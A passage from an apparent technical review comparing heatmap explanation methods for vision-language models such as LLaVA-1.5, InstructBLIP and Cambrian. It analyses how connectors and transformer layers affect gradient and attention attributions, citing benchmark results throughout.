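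The V* scores depend heavily on how the program handles large images. For the table, it cut each image into blocks, computed a map for each block and joined the maps. Without the blocks, relative attention on LLaVA-1.5 falls from 62.30 to 47.64. Pixel gradients on InstructBLIP rise from 37.17 to 42.41, which puts them level with gradient-weighted attention and ahead of relative attention on that model.

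### An earlier test on BLIP-2

Two years earlier, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) compared pixel gradients with gradient-weighted attention on BLIP-2 in *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering*. They applied the same edge filter and box-drawing procedure to both maps, so their comparison is fairer than the later one.

| TextVQA accuracy | BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | BLIP-2 with OPT |
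|---|---|---|
| No crop | 25.91 | 23.93 |
| Pixel gradients | 29.86 | 25.07 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 34.26 | 26.77 |
| Human crop | 37.68 | 31.21 |

Pixel gradients achieve 47 per cent of the gain from gradient-weighted attention with the FlanT5 language model, and also 47 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 in the 2025 results. The match is partly coincidence, because the cropping procedures differ, but the results don't suggest that a Q-Former degrades pixel gradients more than a projector does.

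Neither map helped much on 109 questions chosen because they concern small details and BLIP-2 had answered them wrongly. Accuracy, which includes partial credit for answers that only a few annotators gave, rose from 33.94 to 34.68 with pixel gradients and to 34.77 with gradient-weighted attention, while a human-chosen crop gave 42.29. Three separate vision models that chose the crop without using BLIP-2's internals all did better than either map. So whatever limited the heatmaps on these questions affected both about equally.

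### A second run with different results

In *Head-Aware Visual Cropping*, Xie, Pan and Zhang (2026) reran the three methods on both models as baselines for their own method. On LLaVA-1.5, the TextVQA gains are close to the earlier ones, but on InstructBLIP they are far smaller.

| Gain on TextVQA, in points | LLaVA-1.5 (2025) | LLaVA-1.5 (2026) | InstructBLIP (2025) | InstructBLIP (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
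| Relative attention | 7.4 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 8.3 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| Pixel gradients | 3.9 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 0.7 |

Taken alone, the 2026 paper's figures suggest that the Q-Former harms gradients. On LLaVA-1.5, weighting attention by gradients beats relative attention, which uses no gradients. On InstructBLIP, gradient weighting has less than half that advantage, and pixel gradients have almost none.

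However, relative attention also lost more than half of its earlier gain on InstructBLIP, which a fault in the gradients can't explain. Something else in the second run must have differed, perhaps how the program added the crop's tokens to the input. Xie and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. But in their tests on POPE, A-OKVQA, VQAv2 and GQA, pixel gradients gave InstructBLIP the highest accuracy of the three methods, beating the runner-up by 0.1 to 0.5 points. On V*, all three methods lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy, whereas in 2025 all three had raised it.

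Xie and colleagues' own method first selects attention heads by showing the model 1,000 pictures of text and keeping the heads whose strongest attention lands on the word the model is reading. On TextVQA, this raised accuracy from 47.87 with all heads to 56.52. Ranking the selected heads by gradients raised it only to 57.29, so most of the gain came from the selected heads' attention alone.

### What an accurate answer reveals about the heatmap

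Accuracy after cropping measures heatmap quality only indirectly, because the box must contain the detail and the language model must then use the crop. Zhang and colleagues explain LLaVA-1.5's larger gains from cropping by noting that InstructBLIP's developers kept its language model frozen, so it never learned to handle the extra tokens. In their results, LLaVA-1.5 does gain more on V*, but InstructBLIP gains more on TextVQA.

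One reason is that InstructBLIP has more to gain. Zhang and colleagues also tested crops based on boxes people had drawn around the answer, for 4,370 of the TextVQA questions. These crops raise average accuracy from about 47 to 64 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from about 33 to 61 per cent for InstructBLIP. Pixel gradients achieve roughly 23 per cent of that gain on LLaVA-1.5 and 32 per cent on InstructBLIP. With the 2026 gains, the shares would be 27 and 2 per cent.

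The crop size also differs because the smallest window matches the model's input size, 336 pixels on a side for LLaVA-1.5 and 224 for InstructBLIP. On an average TextVQA picture, that is about 14 per cent of the area for LLaVA-1.5 and 6 per cent for InstructBLIP. A smaller window enlarges the detail more but is more likely to miss it, so the same heatmap could lead to different gains in the two models.

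A crop from a random place gives a baseline. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, it lowered TextVQA accuracy from 46.36 to 45.95, so extra tokens alone don't help, and a clear gain means the heatmap carried some information about the right place. But the score depends only on the chosen window, so the map can be wrong everywhere else. A gain also doesn't show that the map is faithful to the original answer. If the model couldn't read a sign and guessed, a crop of the sign helps whether or not the guess depended on the sign's patches. None of the three papers reports deletion or insertion scores, which other researchers have computed for LLaVA.

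Zhang and colleagues measured one heatmap without any cropping. They divided the relative attention inside the box around the answer by its average over all boxes of the same size. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model attended to the answer's box no more than to the average box. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL (which also has a resampler), and it was about as high when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The two-factor map can therefore find the right region through a resampler, at least without gradients.

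### Do the queries specialise?

*Slot-VLM* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2024) plots the cross-attention of all 32 queries in BLIP-2 for two pictures, separately for each of the 12 heads. The same query attended to different regions in different heads, and the paper reports no obvious evidence that different queries captured different content. A query that collected only the sign, or only the man's shirt, would be easy to trace because its attention would form a compact patch. Averaging the heads, as Zhang and colleagues do for relative attention, merges a query's separate regions into one blurred area.

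Yao and colleagues saw more structure in a small 64-query Q-Former they trained themselves. In a picture of zebras, some queries responded to whole animals, others to stripes or to the grass behind them. But many queries repeated each other. In a picture of several remote controls, two queries had nearly identical maps, both on the lower right of one remote, and none covered the purple and red buttons that the caption mentioned. The heatmap for the caption then highlighted the wrong place. When the same model used a linear projector instead, the heatmap highlighted the correct remote.

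Yao and colleagues come close to the comparison that BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 can't provide. They kept the image encoder, language model and training data the same, changed only the connector, and made both heatmaps explain the same caption. But they show only a few pictures and give no scores for the maps, so the difference could be smaller or larger on a full test set.

### How much location survives

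They did score how well the models themselves locate objects, by asking for the coordinates of the object that a phrase describes, on RefCOCO+ and two similar datasets. The Q-Former had 144 queries in this test. A third connector averaged each 2-by-2 group of neighbouring patches, which also left 144 tokens.

| Accuracy in per cent | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projector, 576 tokens | 46.9 | 41.6 | 46.3 |
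| Averaged neighbours, 144 tokens | 43.4 | 38.5 | 39.3 |
| Q-Former, 144 tokens | 15.1 | 10.5 | 11.6 |

Reducing the tokens from 576 to 144 lowers scores by 3 to 7 points if every token still corresponds to a location in the image, and by about 30 or more if it doesn't. The loss comes mainly from how the Q-Former mixes the patches, not from having fewer tokens. Yao and colleagues concede that the choice of connector may matter less with much more training data than they used.

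In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether the query tokens encode location. They trained a probe, a single linear layer, on the Q-Former's output for three tasks. In RefCOCOg, the probe predicts an object's coordinates. In VSR, it predicts whether a caption about the relation between two objects is true. In the third task, the picture is a 3-by-3 grid and the probe predicts whether an object is in a given cell, such as the middle right. Guessing gives 50 per cent on VSR and the grid task.

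| Accuracy in per cent | RefCOCOg | VSR | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2's Q-Former, frozen | 30.3 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| BLIP-2's Q-Former, trained with the probe | 71.7 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| InstructBLIP's Q-Former, frozen | 19.9 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| InstructBLIP's Q-Former, trained with the probe | 69.3 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

A simple probe can recover little location information from the frozen Q-Formers. Probes with four layers did only slightly better on BLIP-2, and the Q-Former's intermediate layers held no more of this information than its last layer. But when Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained the Q-Former along with the probe, the scores rose sharply, so 32 tokens can hold the information. They attribute the frozen Q-Formers' low scores to the training objectives, which don't require location information. For BLIP-2 they used the Q-Former from the first training stage, before it was connected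 to a language model, so the final BLIP-2's tokens may hold somewhat more or less.

Another way to look for lost detail is to train a network to rebuild the patches from the connector's output. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this and measured an average error of 0.087 for LLaVA's projector and 0.796 for the resampler in Idefics2, which compresses 576 patches into 64 tokens. These figures overstate the contrast because the paper used a small network that treats each token separately for LLaVA and a transformer for Idefics2. On another set of pictures, using a transformer for LLaVA too raised the error from 0.050 to 0.237 with the same connector.

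A heatmap can still highlight the right region when the tokens don't carry location. Suppose a query picks up "puppy" from the lower left of the picture but drops the position. The language model can then name the puppy but not locate it. The query's attention weights still point to the lower left, and a gradient that passes through them still arrives there. When Pantazopoulos and colleagues put the grid questions to the full InstructBLIP model, it scored 51 per cent, no better than guessing. Yet in the TextVQA experiment, the two-factor map from the same kind of model favoured the right region in most layers.

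A blurred heatmap on these models can therefore be correct or an error, and the two look the same. If the query mixed content from many patches and the answer depends on the mixture, the blur is correct and a better method won't remove it. If the content came from one patch, the blur is an error that the method introduced by averaging attention heads, ignoring what the patches contain or skipping the exchange between queries. Covering the patches one at a time would distinguish the two cases. If the blur is correct, covering each patch lowers the model's confidence a little, whereas if it is an error, covering a single patch causes nearly all of the drop.

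## LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian: the same methods on different connectors

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) ran up to four explanation methods on each of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian. They blurred parts of the picture, measured how the model's confidence changed, and reported deletion and insertion scores. The questions and scoring were the same for all three models but the connectors differed, so this is probably the closest published work to a direct comparison of connectors.

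LLaVA-1.5 has the simplest connector of the three, the two-layer projector. LLaVA-OneVision also has a small projector but receives the picture at several resolutions, including crops that show finer detail. Cambrian sends the picture through four image encoders, one of them a convolutional network, and merges their outputs by cross-attention in a module called the Spatial Vision Aggregator. The models have seven or eight billion parameters, and each uses a different language model.

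The questions came from MMVP, MMStar, CV-Bench and LLaVA-Bench. MMVP has 300 questions about pictures that CLIP confuses with one another, MMStar has 1,500 that most models can't answer without the picture, and CV-Bench has 2,638 about visual detail. These three are multiple-choice tests, so Xing and colleagues removed the options and let the models answer in their own words, as LLaVA-Bench already did.

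### Which words to explain

Most words in a free-form answer don't depend on the picture. Given a painting and asked who painted it, LLaVA-1.5 generated "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." With the picture fully blurred, it gave Vincent van Gogh instead. The words before the name would fit either painter, and once the model has generated "Leon", it can predict the rest of the name from the text.

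Xing and colleagues therefore compare the probability of each token $a_t$ with the real picture $I$ and with a blurred copy $\tilde I$, keeping the question $Q$ and the earlier tokens the same:

$$\text{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde I, Q).$$

If blurring lowers the probability of "Leon" from 0.6 to 0.003, its log-probability falls by 5.3. If it lowers the probability of "ardo" from 0.99 to 0.98, the log-probability falls by only 0.01. The program keeps the tokens whose log-probability falls by more than a threshold, leaves out the first token because it mostly sets the form of the sentence, and adds up the log-probabilities of the rest. This sum is the score $f$ that every heatmap has to explain. Selecting tokens this way changes the results only modestly. When the mask was optimised for the whole sentence instead, its deletion score on MMVP rose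 from 0.366 to 0.403 and its insertion score fell from 0.811 to 0.784.

### Searching for a mask by gradient descent

Xing and colleagues' own method builds on iGOS++, which was designed for image classifiers. It searches for a small region of the picture that the answer depends on, rather than turning a gradient directly into a heatmap.

The search works on a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each part of the picture. A value of 1 keeps the original pixels and a value of 0 replaces them with blurred ones:

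$$\Phi(M) = I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1 - M).$$

The program then changes $M$ step by step to minimise

$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1-M)) + g(M).$$

The first term is small if blurring the chosen region stops the model from giving its answer, and the second is large if the model still gives that answer when only that region is sharp. The penalty $g$ keeps the region small and smooth. Part of the penalty gets weaker during the search, which makes the mask less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The final heatmap has high values where $M$ is low.

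Plain gradients can stall such a search where the curve is flat. I-GOS, the predecessor of iGOS++, therefore guides each step with integrated gradients, which also include gradients from points along the way to a blurred copy of the image. According to *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), which introduced I-GOS, integrated gradients are less likely to lead the search into a local optimum, but a heatmap made from them in one step is too diffuse to read.

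I-GOS looked only for pixels whose removal lowers the class score. iGOS++ added the insertion term, and *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that this raised the insertion score on fine-grained masks from 59 to 72 per cent. On chest X-rays, iGOS++ showed that a network trained to recognise COVID-19 sometimes relied on letters printed on the image, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse map had highlighted only the chest in general.

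Xing and colleagues replaced the two masks of iGOS++ with one, which cut the time per image from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

### Scores on MMVP

They compared their optimised mask with Grad-CAM, the ICCV version of Chefer's method, and iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which extends integrated gradients beyond the input to inner layers. They rescaled the scores so that the whole picture scores 1 and the blurred one scores 0.

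| MMVP, deletion / insertion | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Cambrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.416 / 0.513 |
| Chefer's method | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.528 / 0.589 | |
| IIA | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.576 / 0.551 | |
| Optimised mask | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.305 / 0.778 | 0.375 / 0.657 |

Chefer's method and Grad-CAM both score worst on LLaVA-1.5, the model with the simplest connector. If more complicated connectors made gradient heatmaps worse, both methods should score best on LLaVA-1.5.

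The table has no random heatmap for comparison, but one would get the same average score on insertion and deletion, provided that both tests use the same blurred image as the replacement. This is because removing a random 30 per cent of the picture leaves a random 70 per cent. A heatmap that scores higher on insertion than on deletion therefore does better than chance on balance, and one that scores lower does worse. The next table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for all four sets of questions.

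| Insertion minus deletion | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM | −0.238 | −0.317 | −0.064 | −0.306 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Chefer's method | −0.360 | −0.586 | −0.408 | −0.430 |
| LLaVA-1.5, IIA | 0.404 | 0.537 | 0.427 | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5, optimised mask | 0.445 | 0.661 | 0.563 | 0.506 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.119 | 0.215 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, Chefer's method | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
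| LLaVA-OneVision, IIA | −0.025 | −0.043 | −0.107 | 0.071 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, optimised mask | 0.473 | 0.553 | 0.629 | 0.502 |
| Cambrian, Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.265 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| Cambrian, optimised mask | 0.282 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.414 |

On LLaVA-1.5, Chefer's method and Grad-CAM are worse than chance on every set. Noise alone would put their scores near zero, so the heatmaps must systematically highlight patches that matter less than average. Yet gradient-weighted attention identified useful crops for the same model in the TextVQA tests. Part of the failure may come from how the method was run, such as the choice of layers. Xing and colleagues don't name the layer they used for Grad-CAM either, and on BLIP that choice changed the heatmaps drastically.

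The ranking of the methods also changes between models. IIA comes close to the optimised mask on LLaVA-1.5 but is around chance level on LLaVA-OneVision. On LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM has the second-best deletion score on all four sets and Chefer's method has the second-best insertion score. Both models have projectors, so the type of connector can't explain the change in ranking.

Grad-CAM comes closest to the optimised mask on Cambrian, the only one of the three models with cross-attention. Its insertion score on MMVP is 78 per cent of the mask's, compared with 64 per cent on LLaVA-OneVision and 54 per cent on LLaVA-1.5. Cambrian also has the highest share on the other three sets, at 71 to 76 per cent. Its share is higher partly because the mask scores lower on Cambrian. If the mask had kept its LLaVA-1.5 score of 0.811, Grad-CAM's share on Cambrian would be 63 per cent, still higher than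 on LLaVA-1.5 but by much less.

### Gradients that work in a search but not in a heatmap

The optimised mask depends on gradients as much as the other methods do. At every step of the search, the gradient passes from the answer back through the language model, the connector and the encoders to the pixels. LLaVA-OneVision's original code cropped the picture with non-differentiable operations, which blocked the gradient, so Xing and colleagues had to rewrite them.

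So gradients remain usable after passing through a projector, and even through Cambrian's cross-attention. The failure comes from computing a heatmap from the gradients at the original image alone. IIA's results on LLaVA-1.5 fit this explanation, since IIA averages gradients along a path, which avoids the misleading result that a single gradient gives in a flat region. But IIA scores poorly on LLaVA-OneVision, so averaging doesn't work on every model.

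This argument is limited because the search minimises almost exactly the quantity that the deletion test measures and maximises the one that the insertion test measures, so its mask has an advantage over methods that optimise neither. Gradient descent also computes a new gradient after each small step, so a roughly correct direction can be enough, whereas a heatmap computed from a single gradient keeps all of that gradient's errors. Gradients that work in a search may therefore still be noisier in one model than in another.

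The search is also sensitive to its settings. When Xing and colleagues raised the weight of the fading penalty from 0.1 to 1, the mask's deletion score for LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP rose to 0.514 and its insertion score fell to 0.705, both worse than IIA's.

### Other differences between the three models

The models' answers depend on the picture to different degrees. For 25.3 per cent of MMVP questions, blurring the picture lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30 per cent. The share was 16.3 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision and 3.3 per cent for Cambrian. A heatmap has little to explain if the answer comes from the text, so this difference could have made LLaVA-1.5's heatmaps look worse. Xing and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only the questions for which all three models' answers clearly depended on the picture, about 35 per cent of MMVP. Each model still wrote its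 own answer, so the words being explained were not the same, and those answers may still have depended on the picture to different degrees.

Chefer's method and IIA have no scores on Cambrian because they require transformers and one of Cambrian's encoders is convolutional. As a result, the experiment never tests Chefer's rules on a cross-attention connector like Cambrian's, the kind they were written for. Xing and colleagues add that matching features in different layers to regions of the picture is unreliable when a model uses several encoders or resolutions. This problem also applies to LLaVA-OneVision, and it could make heatmaps drawn from inner layers less accurate even if the gradients themselves were reliable.

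They also ran the optimised mask on more models, and the results suggest that cross-attention may have a drawback that doesn't show up in the main comparison. Mini-Gemini uses cross-attention to add detail from a high-resolution copy of the picture, and its seven-billion-parameter version has the same language model as LLaVA-1.5.

| MMVP, optimised mask | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.366 | 0.811 |
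| LLaVA-OneVision, three sizes | 0.304–0.313 | 0.754–0.792 |
| Cambrian, three sizes | 0.375–0.424 | 0.657–0.692 |
| Mini-Gemini, four versions | 0.471–0.478 | 0.661–0.674 |

Every model with cross-attention scores worse in both tests than every model with only a projector. The search may be harder when its gradients pass through cross-attention, or these models may use more of the image. If the evidence is spread evenly over the image, every ranking scores about 0.5 in both tests, so no search can do better. Xing and colleagues favour an explanation like the second for Cambrian, whose heatmaps cover broad areas and whose answers tend to describe the whole scene. A gradient-free search on the same models could distinguish the two explanations, because it would score just as badly if the evidence were spread out.

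The language model's size mattered little. LLaVA-OneVision's deletion score hardly changed between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and the vision components had a statistically significant effect ($p = 0.0008$) while the language model's size did not ($p = 0.121$).

### A gradient-free search on newer models

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, using LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 but not Cambrian or Mini-Gemini. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 combine neighbouring image tokens and convert them with a small network, so all three models tested belong with the projector models.

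Their method, EAGLE, divides the picture into up to 64 irregular regions and ranks them by choosing one at a time. In each round it tries every remaining region and picks the one that does most to raise the answer's probability when only the chosen regions are visible and to lower it when they are hidden. Ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 trials. On LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE took 258 seconds to explain one caption, compared with 36 for the optimised mask and 15 for LLaVA-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM.

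EAGLE had the best deletion and insertion scores on every model, but it too searches for explanations that score well on them. The pointing game, scored here on the bounding boxes of objects named in the captions, is a more neutral test because none of the methods is designed to do well on it. The comparison includes TAM, which computes its maps from the model's activations without gradients.

| Hits in the pointing game, per cent | LLaVA-CAM | TAM | Optimised mask | EAGLE |
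|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.7 | 18.2 | 66.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 10.5 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 21.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 | 77.9 |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 32.0 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 80.5 |

LLaVA-CAM and the optimised mask both need gradients from the same model, but the mask hits the object about two to six times as often. The mask had no built-in advantage in this comparison, so the result supports the view that the fault lies in how gradients are turned into an explanation rather than in the gradients themselves. EAGLE beats the mask by a smaller but consistent margin, even though none of these models has cross-attention.

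TAM does far worse on LLaVA-1.5 than on the other models. TAM uses no gradients, so something else about LLaVA-1.5 makes some heatmaps fail. This may also have contributed to the poor results for Chefer's method and Grad-CAM.

A result from Chen and colleagues on MMVP with LLaVA-1.5 contradicts Xing and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also scored the words most sensitive to the picture, but the optimised mask had an insertion score of 0.583 and a deletion score of 0.578, barely better than chance. LLaVA-CAM did about the same, with 0.608 and 0.604, while EAGLE reached 0.687 and 0.503. Xing and colleagues had filtered the questions and rescaled the scores, which enlarges differences, but rescaling alone would hardly turn such a small gap into one of 0.445. Chen and colleagues describe the mask method as sensitive to its parameters, and Xing and colleagues' own tests with the penalty make that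 plausible. The mask's near-perfect insertion scores on LLaVA-1.5 shouldn't be taken as typical until a third group has repeated the test.

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a different set of methods on the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The paper's own map sums each image token's direct contribution to the next word's score through all the attention layers. It needs no backward pass and ignores effects that pass through other tokens. The table gives the model's rescaled confidence on captions after 30 per cent of the picture was removed or restored.

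| Qwen2.5-VL, captions | Removed (lower is better) | Restored (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| TAM | 73.3 | 45.2 |
| Rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Direct contributions | 50.3 | 45.2 |

AttnLRP propagates relevance scores backwards through the same network as Grad-CAM, using special rules for attention, and does far better. A backward pass can therefore give a good heatmap on this model if the rules suit it. Grad-CAM's figures are identical in every column to those of CAM, an older method that does not use gradients, so the program may not have computed a true Grad-CAM map.

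### Chefer's method in deep language models

Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) brought Chefer's method to LLaVA with *LVLM-Interpret*, an interactive tool for inspecting such models. In their case study, they applied it to the self-attention layers of LLaVA-1.5's language model. When they asked about the door of a garbage truck, the answer changed between open and closed depending on how they phrased the question, and the text tokens had more relevance than the image tokens. When they recoloured a man's yellow shirt purple or green, the answer changed to match, and the image tokens had more relevance than the text tokens. These examples suggest that the method can show whether an answer depends on the image at all. They didn't score the heatmaps, so we don't know whether the method highlighted the right parts of the image.

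In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) found a reason why it might not be. He ran Chefer's method on Qwen2.5-VL 32B, once through all the language model's layers and once through only the last twelve. He compared the results with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions, and measured deletion and insertion over the first 30 per cent of the image.

| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | Rank correlation with people | Deletion | Insertion |
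|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer's method, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| People's own maps | | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Leaving out the early layers turned one of the worst heatmaps into the second best. Shen attributes this to small errors that accumulate as the method adds relevance from layer to layer, and says the language models in current systems are deep enough for these errors to dominate the result. All these layers come after the connector, which stayed the same throughout, so it can't have caused either the failure or the recovery. Xing and colleagues didn't try a version with fewer layers, so we don't know whether it would have improved Chefer's method on LLaVA-1.5.

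Shen's method, GLIMPSE, keeps all the layers but gives later ones more weight. Its depth weights grow by a factor of $e^{0.2}$ per layer, which puts about 90% of the total weight on the last twelve layers before a second factor adjusts for the size of the gradients. Without the depth weights, the correlation with the human data fell to −0.167. GLIMPSE's success is further evidence that relevance from the early layers does more harm than good unless it is down-weighted.

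Shen also disputes Xing and colleagues' conclusion that models such as LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision use different parts of the picture from people. Xing and colleagues took as evidence the rank correlations of about −0.2 between their masks for these models and the same collection of human maps. Shen argues that a search for the smallest sufficient region will miss much of what the model uses. The two studies used different models, so the correlations aren't directly comparable, but in Shen's tests, changing only the choice of layers changed the sign of the correlation. The human maps also did better on deletion and insertion than any automatic method, which would be surprising if the model had relied on quite different parts of the picture.

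### Whether image tokens keep their place

A heatmap on LLaVA-1.5 could also fail if the encoder has moved an object's information to tokens elsewhere in the grid. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They used photographs with one small object, keeping only those where LLaVA-1.5 recognised the object but no longer did when noise covered it. They then replaced selected image tokens, after the projector, with an average token and counted how often the model stopped recognising the object.

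| Share of correct answers lost, per cent | Describing the picture | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the object and next to it (33 on average) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| 40 tokens chosen by integrated gradients | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| 40 random tokens | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unusually large tokens (3 on average) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The information about an object is mostly in the tokens on and near it. Removing only the tokens directly on the object (13 on average) made the model fail on 33 per cent of the descriptions, so much of the information has spread to neighbouring positions, but not across the picture. Removing the unusually large tokens, which some researchers believe hold a summary of the whole image, had little effect.

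Neo and colleagues also blocked attention from all the other image tokens to the bottom row of the picture, and the answers didn't change. In MAGMA, the heat at the edges had suggested that content collects in the last image tokens, but LLaVA-1.5 doesn't seem to need this, at least for naming objects. *Cross-Modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang et al.) describes content moving from the image to the words of the question in the middle layers, and on to the last position in the higher ones. A heatmap can still locate this content if the method traces it back to the image tokens at the input, where it keeps its position in the picture.

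The sample for LLaVA-1.5 may be small. The paper reports a total of 4,318 photographs, but nearly all the percentages for the first two tasks are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, as they would be with about 40 pictures. A related model, LLaVA-Phi, gave similar results to LLaVA-1.5, with more finely graded percentages. It lost 83 per cent of its descriptions when the tokens on and around the object were removed, and 61 per cent when the 40 tokens chosen by integrated gradients were removed.

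Integrated gradients thus found tokens that mattered far more than random ones but missed many of the decisive ones. Neo and colleagues had to remove between 60 and 100 of the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest to damage LLaVA-1.5's descriptions as much as removing the 33 tokens on and around the object did. The projector can't have caused these misses, because the tokens come after it and the gradient only passed back through the language model.

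## Plain transformers: gradient errors without any connector

Grad-CAM did badly even on ViT-Base, an image classifier with no text and no connector. The poor heatmaps from image-text models may therefore come from their many ordinary transformer layers rather than from the connector.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where two such errors arise. They took gradient times input and checked, layer by layer, whether the total relevance stays the same. For the numbers $x_i$ that enter a layer and the numbers $y_j$ that leave it, the relevance is

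$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}, \qquad R(y_j) = y_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}.$$

A layer conserves relevance if the two sums are equal. A linear layer without a bias does this, but layer normalisation and attention don't.

### Layer normalisation wipes out the total

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ from a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

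$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every $x_i$ grows by 1 per cent, the numerator and the denominator both grow by about 1 per cent, and the output hardly changes. The sum of $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ measures the effect of exactly this kind of uniform stretch, so it must be close to zero. Ali and colleagues give the precise relation:

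$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance survives.

Suppose a token has two numbers, $x = (3, 1)$. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalized output is $(1, -1)$. Let the score be the first output, $F = y_1 = 1$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, every pair whose first number is larger gives the same output, so the score's slope with respect to each input is zero and neither input gets any credit. Yet swapping the two numbers would change the score from 1 to −1.

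In longer vectors, individual numbers can get large scores, but the positive and negative scores cancel when a program adds them up to colour a patch. The residual connection carries some relevance around the layer but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a token is the sum of its original content $u$ and an update $v$ from an earlier layer, and the next layer normalises that sum. The relevance that returns through the normalisation must add up to zero, so if $u$ gets 2, $v$ gets −2, whatever each contributed to the answer.

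### Attention miscounts it

A text token with the value $x'$ that attends to several patches receives $y = \sum_i p_i x_i$, where the softmax computes the weights $p_i$ from raw scores $q_i$. Each patch enters this formula twice, as the content $x_i$ and as part of its raw score $q_i$.

If all the patches grow by 1 per cent, so do their contents and their raw scores. The change in content accounts for $R(y)$, the correct total. The change in raw scores shifts the weights and adds a second term. The text token also influences the raw scores, so its own relevance adds the same term again:

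$$\sum_i R(x_i) + R(x') = R(y) + 2\,\text{Cov}_p(q, x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}.$$

The covariance, weighted by the $p_i$, is zero only if the raw scores are unrelated to the contents. That is unlikely, because the model computes the raw scores from the contents.

Suppose two patches have contents 2 and 0 and raw attention scores 1.1 and 0, which give them weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The text token receives 1.5, which we take as the output to explain. Gradient times input gives 1.91 to the first patch and 0.41 to the text token, for a total of 2.32 instead of 1.5.

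The covariance term can also be negative, which shrinks the total or even changes its sign. Ali and colleagues found that the summed relevance was almost anticorrelated with the output of a transformer that recognises handwritten digits. The simple relevance rule that Chefer and colleagues corrected in their CVPR version has a similar fault. When a layer multiplies two matrices, the rule assigns the full total to each of them.

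### A saturated softmax hides the effect of removal

The slope of an attention weight $p_i$ with respect to its own raw score is $p_i(1 - p_i)$. This slope is 0.25 when the weight is one half and approaches zero when one patch receives nearly all the attention.

If an empty patch has a raw score of 10 and a content of 0, and another patch has a raw score of 0 and a content of 5, the empty patch gets 99.995 per cent of the attention and the text token receives only 0.0002. Removing the empty patch would give all the attention to the other patch, and the text token would receive 5. Gradient times input gives the empty patch a relevance of about −0.002. The sign is right, since the empty patch reduces what the text token receives, but the magnitude is about two thousand times too small. This error is separate from the two conservation failures, and correcting the totals doesn't remove it.

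### Treating two factors as constants

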